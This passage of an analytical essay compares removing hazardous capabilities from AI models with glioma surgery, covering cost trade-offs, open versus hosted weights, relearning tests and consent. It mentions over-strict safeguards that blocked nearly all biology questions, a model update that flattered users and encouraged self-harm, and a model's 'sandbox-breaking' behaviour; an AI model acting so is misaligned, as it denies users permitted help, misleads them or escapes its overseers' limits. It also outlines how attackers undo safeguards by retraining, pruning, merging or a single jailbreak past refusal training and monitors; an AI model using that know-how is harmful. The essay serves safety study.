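Two more measurements would help settle how much to remove. The first is to compare K3.1 Pro's coding scores with those of the same model without the removal. Moonshot's headline scores compare it with rival models, so they don't show how much useful ability the removal took away. If the version without the removal codes no better, Moonshot could probably have removed more. The second is a relearning test. Much of what is known about software flaws is public, and an attacker could train the model on it again. If a little training restores the lost 9.5 points, the removal doesn't protect much.

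### How release conditions change the choice

A developer who keeps the weights private can add other safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring. Let $m$ be the share of the harm that gets past them. The total cost is then

$$J(a) = m\,H\,R(a) + V\,C(a),$$

and the stopping condition becomes

$$\frac{-R'(a)}{C'(a)} = \frac{V}{mH}.$$

With open weights, $m$ is close to one, because users can strip out refusal training and run the model without monitoring. Suppose good safeguards on a hosted model bring $m$ down to 0.1. Removal then has to eliminate ten times as much hazard per unit of lost ability to be worthwhile, so the developer should remove less, as a breast surgeon can accept a narrower margin when the patient will have radiotherapy.

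In the GPT-2 example, if one unit of perplexity is worth five points of leakage, GraphSU is the best choice for open weights. With $m$ at 0.1, the threshold rises from 5 points of leakage per unit of perplexity to 50. GraphSU removes only 23.3, so the developer should stay with SELU, which amounts to removing nothing and relying on the safeguards.

That conclusion is only as good as the estimate of $m$. Safeguards can fail together, for example when one jailbreak gets past both the refusal training and the monitor. Someone could also steal the weights. If the chance of theft is $p$, the effective value is

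$$m_{\text{eff}} = p + (1-p)\,m,$$

so a 5% chance of theft raises $m$ from 0.1 to 0.145. A developer who expects to publish the weights later should use the value for open weights from the start.

Open weights also change how to measure $R$. For a hosted model that users can't retrain, the relevant hazard is what they can get out of it with prompts, but for an open model it is what they can get after retraining. If retraining cheaply restores everything that was removed, $R$ stays almost the same however aggressive the removal is, and any other abilities the model loses are lost for nothing. The protein models described earlier come close to this, since less than $80 of computing restored what the filter had kept out. When retraining is that cheap, the developer needs a more durable method or a different decision about release, rather than a more aggressive setting.

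Restricted access can also justify removing more. A developer could offer the full model to vetted hospitals and security teams, and a version with many capabilities removed to everyone else. The people who most need the removed knowledge would still have it, so $V$ would be lower for the public version. But the developer would have to do the vetting, and it would exclude people who have a good reason to ask but no institution behind them, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

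A developer can also release a model through its own apps and programming interface before publishing the weights, watch how people misuse it, and remove more capabilities if necessary. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available this way on 23 October and set 4 November as the deadline for publishing the weights. Twelve days is a short time for this work, but once the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw them, even if it releases a safer version.

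Governments may also take part of the decision away from developers. In October 2026, China proposed draft export controls, still open for comment, that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that discover software flaws, AsiaOne reports. A legal limit like this would cap the residual hazard, whatever weights the developer preferred.

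## Whether the comparison with surgery holds

Moonshot could compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the removal. No surgeon can operate on the same patient twice from the same starting point. Differences like this affect how much developers can learn from surgeons, so it helps to set out the case for the comparison step by step:

1. The thing to remove is mixed with useful function.
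2. Surgeons and developers can measure both what remains and what the removal destroys.
3. What remains can grow back.
4. Removal has a cost that is hard to undo.
5. Developers can therefore borrow surgeons' methods of measuring and stopping, though not their numbers.

The first four statements are all true of glioma surgery. They fit AI models less well.

### Dual use

Unlike a tumour, hazardous knowledge often has legitimate uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, gives two examples from biology. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. In computer security, Barez and colleagues point out that defenders need the same detailed knowledge of vulnerabilities as intruders. A model that has lost this knowledge may also fail to recognise and avoid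 similar flaws, so removing it can create a new hazard. Removing the underlying science would be worse still. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) says that removing all of high-school chemistry, so that a model could not work out anything dangerous from it, would probably be too broad.

One reply is that gliomas can also contain functioning brain tissue. *Functional connectivity between tumor region and resting-state networks as imaging biomarker* cites stimulation studies that found working tissue even where the tumour looked grossly abnormal, and experiments in which neurons formed synapses with glioma cells.

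Glioma surgery is a good comparison for the loss of adjacent knowledge, such as the general medicine a model may lose along with virology, but a poor one for the loss of the virology itself. In a glioma, the harmful and useful cells are different cells that share the same space, so a drug that killed every glioma cell and spared every neuron would end the surgeon's dilemma. The developer's dilemma would remain even with a perfectly selective unlearning method, because the same knowledge serves both harmful and useful purposes. Removing the knowledge of how to grow a virus would still take it away from vaccine researchers.

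When knowledge has important uses for both good and harm, developers also have to decide who should have it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one approach, which is to release the same underlying model as two products. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Surgeons can't choose who gets a capability in this way, and neither can developers who publish their models' weights.

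The claim that hazard is mixed with useful function is therefore true of models, but it understates the problem. The comparison with surgery fits best for something like a finished recipe for a weapon, which resembles a tumour more closely because it has few defensive uses. If hazardous knowledge were separate, like a benign lump in its capsule, developers could remove all of it and would not need a rule for when to stop, though they would still have to test for anything left behind.

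### Measuring hazard without counting harm

Developers can measure collateral loss at least as well as surgeons can, since they can ask a model thousands of questions before and after the removal. Residual hazard is harder to measure because developers have no final outcome to check the tests against.

Cancer doctors, including surgeons, do have such an outcome. Duffau cites the EORTC 22845 trial, which compared early with delayed radiotherapy in patients with low-grade glioma. After early radiotherapy, tumours took significantly longer to progress, but patients lived no longer. Researchers learned by counting deaths that slower growth was not the good stand-in for longer life that it had seemed.

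The corresponding outcome for a developer is an attack that would not have happened without the model. Such attacks should be rare, and attackers seldom say which tools they used. Even a record with no attacks would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If developers released 50 models with similar residual hazards and none led to a serious attack, the risk could still be nearly 6% per release. A risk that high would produce 50 releases in a row without a serious attack about one time in 20.

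Relearning tests are the best available substitute, but few developers report them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from hostile retraining before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour when people can tamper with it.

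Developers can measure how much of a capability a given attack recovers, but not how much harm would follow, so any cap on the residual hazard is partly a guess. The tests can still show which of two removals left less of the capability behind, if several kinds of test agree. Measuring collateral loss requires neither these tests nor an estimate of harm.

### Natural recurrence and deliberate restoration

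A glioma grows back because its cells divide, without anyone helping it, and its behaviour is fairly regular. Patel and colleagues report that most glioblastomas recur within 2 cm of the cavity left by surgery. Because of this regularity, patients can use averages to estimate what to expect.

An attacker who fails can try another method, and only one attacker has to succeed. Suppose 300 people each have a 1% chance of restoring a removed capability. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

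$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The chance that at least one attacker succeeds would be lower if they all used the same method, since they would tend to fail together. Still, removing a capability would give little protection if 1% of attackers could undo it, whereas a cancer treatment that failed in only 1% of patients would be a great success. The first attacker to succeed could publish the restored weights for everyone else to download.

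According to Casper and colleagues, people have retrained thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Disabling a refusal is easier than restoring missing knowledge, so this number is better evidence of how many people are willing to try to restore it than of how many would succeed.

Casper and colleagues also found that safeguards did worse when researchers other than their developers attacked them. Developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When outsiders tested such defences, the best withstood only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because each step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would be 4,800 examples. But outsiders' results are more reliable, because outsiders have less reason to stop at the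 first attack that fails.

Besides retraining a model, an attacker can prune it, merge it with another or store its weights at lower precision. A safeguard that resists some of these changes can fail against others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to simulate the most damaging kinds of tampering before release and to consider the whole range of modified versions that might follow.

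The average rate at which a removed capability returns still matters for companies that retrain a model for ordinary reasons. A hazardous capability that returns through such retraining, as happened after circuit breaking, resembles a tumor that recurs naturally. A developer should report the average result for ordinary retraining and the worst result for deliberate attacks.

A capability that is only partly removed from a model can therefore return, but surgeons' recurrence rates are a poor guide to how often attackers will succeed. People paid to break into computer systems have more relevant experience. If the capability couldn't return, as with a securely hosted model that users can't retrain, testing with prompts would be enough. The developer would still need to measure what else the model loses and decide when to stop removing.

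### Copies and irreversible release

Removing a capability from a model does no permanent damage as long as the developer keeps the original, so developers can run experiments that surgeons can't. Patel and colleagues explain that ethical and practical obstacles have so far prevented any randomised comparison of wider and standard glioma resection. A developer can make ten identical copies of a model, treat each differently, and attribute any differences larger than chance to the treatments. Data filtering is harder to redo, and Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run.

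Hosted models are easier to correct after release than open-weight models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of open models can't make users install a corrected version.

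Developers can also relax safeguards that turn out to be too strict. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent almost all biology questions to an older and less capable model. Two months later the company rewrote the rules, and Constantin reports that the number of biology questions diverted fell by about 85%. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Anthropic could change these safeguards so easily because they sit in front of the model and remove nothing from it.

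Surgeons have reason to start with a small removal because they can't put tissue back but can often operate again, as Duffau has done up to four times on some patients. Developers who publish a model's weights instead have reason to start with a large removal and restore abilities as the evidence improves. They can't take back a hazard they failed to remove, but if they remove too much, they can publish a better version later, and users who missed the lost ability will have good reason to download it.

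This argument has limits. A surgeon who leaves tumour behind cannot always correct the mistake later, because a glioma can become more malignant between operations. In a model, removing a great deal helps only if the removal lasts.

Some developers may be able to delay the irreversible step. In split deployment, users run part of a model on their own machines while the developer keeps the remaining layers on a server and can withdraw access to them. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and that nobody yet knows how well the method would protect a large one. The model also runs more slowly because the users' machines and the server must constantly exchange data.

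The claim that removing a capability does damage that is hard to undo is therefore mostly false until the model's weights are public. Until then, developers don't have surgeons' reason for starting small. They still need to measure before and after, as surgeons do, because they can't choose between ten edited copies of a model without measuring them.

### Who bears the risks and who consents

In cancer surgery, the patient bears both the risk of leaving tumour behind and the risk of losing function. The surgeon can explain the choice and ask the patient which risk matters more. Patel and colleagues cite research in which patients with glioblastoma wanted to discuss frankly the functions they might lose, and a review that linked shared decisions with less regret.

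The risks from an AI model fall on different people. Students and researchers lose a useful tool if the developer removes too much, while the victims of removing too little may be people who have never used the model. Open models also cross borders, as the *Singapore Consensus* notes, so many of those people live under governments with no authority over the developer.

The loss is uneven among users too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Almost all biology questions could be blocked without exceeding that average, because most people weren't asking any. Biologists lost nearly all access to the best model for their professional questions, while most other users would hardly have noticed. Biologists could still use another model, but a patient who loses the ability to speak has no alternative.

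No single person can therefore make the choice a patient makes. Users have reason to prefer a light removal, while people who never use the model have reason to prefer a heavy one. The developer decides, but usually bears only a small share of either harm and earns money from the release. Antibiotics are a closer medical comparison than surgery. The patient benefits, but resistant bacteria can spread to people who never agreed to the treatment, so doctors follow prescribing rules as well as patients' wishes.

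Surgeons' methods of measuring loss don't depend on who bears it, though AI developers should report the loss separately for the groups most affected. Removing capabilities from AI has no equivalent of the patient's consent. Public limits on how much hazard may remain, set by someone other than the developer, could partly serve the same purpose as consent.

### Decades of follow-up and months of use

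Duffau follows some patients for 15 years or more, and reports that more than half of those with low-grade gliomas survive for over 20 years. Duffau considers a median follow-up of 14.2 months too short to judge the long-term value of the drug vorasidenib. AI models don't stay in use for nearly as many years as these patients are followed. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, with version 5.1 in between.

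If a developer replaces a hosted model after five months and keeps the old weights secure, it doesn't matter what someone could have done with that model five years later. But an open model's weights remain available while attackers get better tools. Barez and colleagues complain that current tests mostly examine a model right after unlearning and reveal little about its behaviour over longer periods.

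Replacing models also limits what developers can learn from old results. A 1990s trial on melanoma patients is still informative partly because human skin hasn't changed. A new model may differ from the last one in design and training data, so developers have to retest a removal method that worked before.

But models have an advantage over patients because their saved weights don't change over time. Researchers can take a model treated in 2024 and attack it with the methods of 2026. If they attacked a fixed set of treated models every year, they would learn how long each removal method lasts. They could also track models after release. Casper and colleagues describe techniques that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, which could help researchers find a treated model's descendants and test whether the capability has returned.

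Developers therefore have to work without decades of outcome data, but they can still follow up. The lesson from surgery that still applies is to schedule repeat tests in advance and keep testing for as long as people can use the model.

### Methods and numbers

The four statements about mixing, measurement, return and cost are only partly true of models, so they don't justify copying surgical practice as a whole. Developers need a separate reason for each method they borrow, and for two of the methods that reason has nothing to do with tumours. In both fields, a comparison group shows what would have happened without the treatment. Judges who don't know which treatment they are assessing are less likely to favour one, whether they are examining patients or reading a model's answers.

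Most numbers from surgery don't transfer to AI models. For example, the electrical current at which a surgeon starts to cut more cautiously depends on how electricity spreads through brain tissue, and nothing in a model's weights corresponds to that. Even within surgery, margins set for one organ don't apply to another.

The exceptions are numbers that come from arithmetic alone. For example, the rule that counts a site as positive after two failures in three trials would give as many false alarms with a model as with a patient if both made random mistakes equally often.
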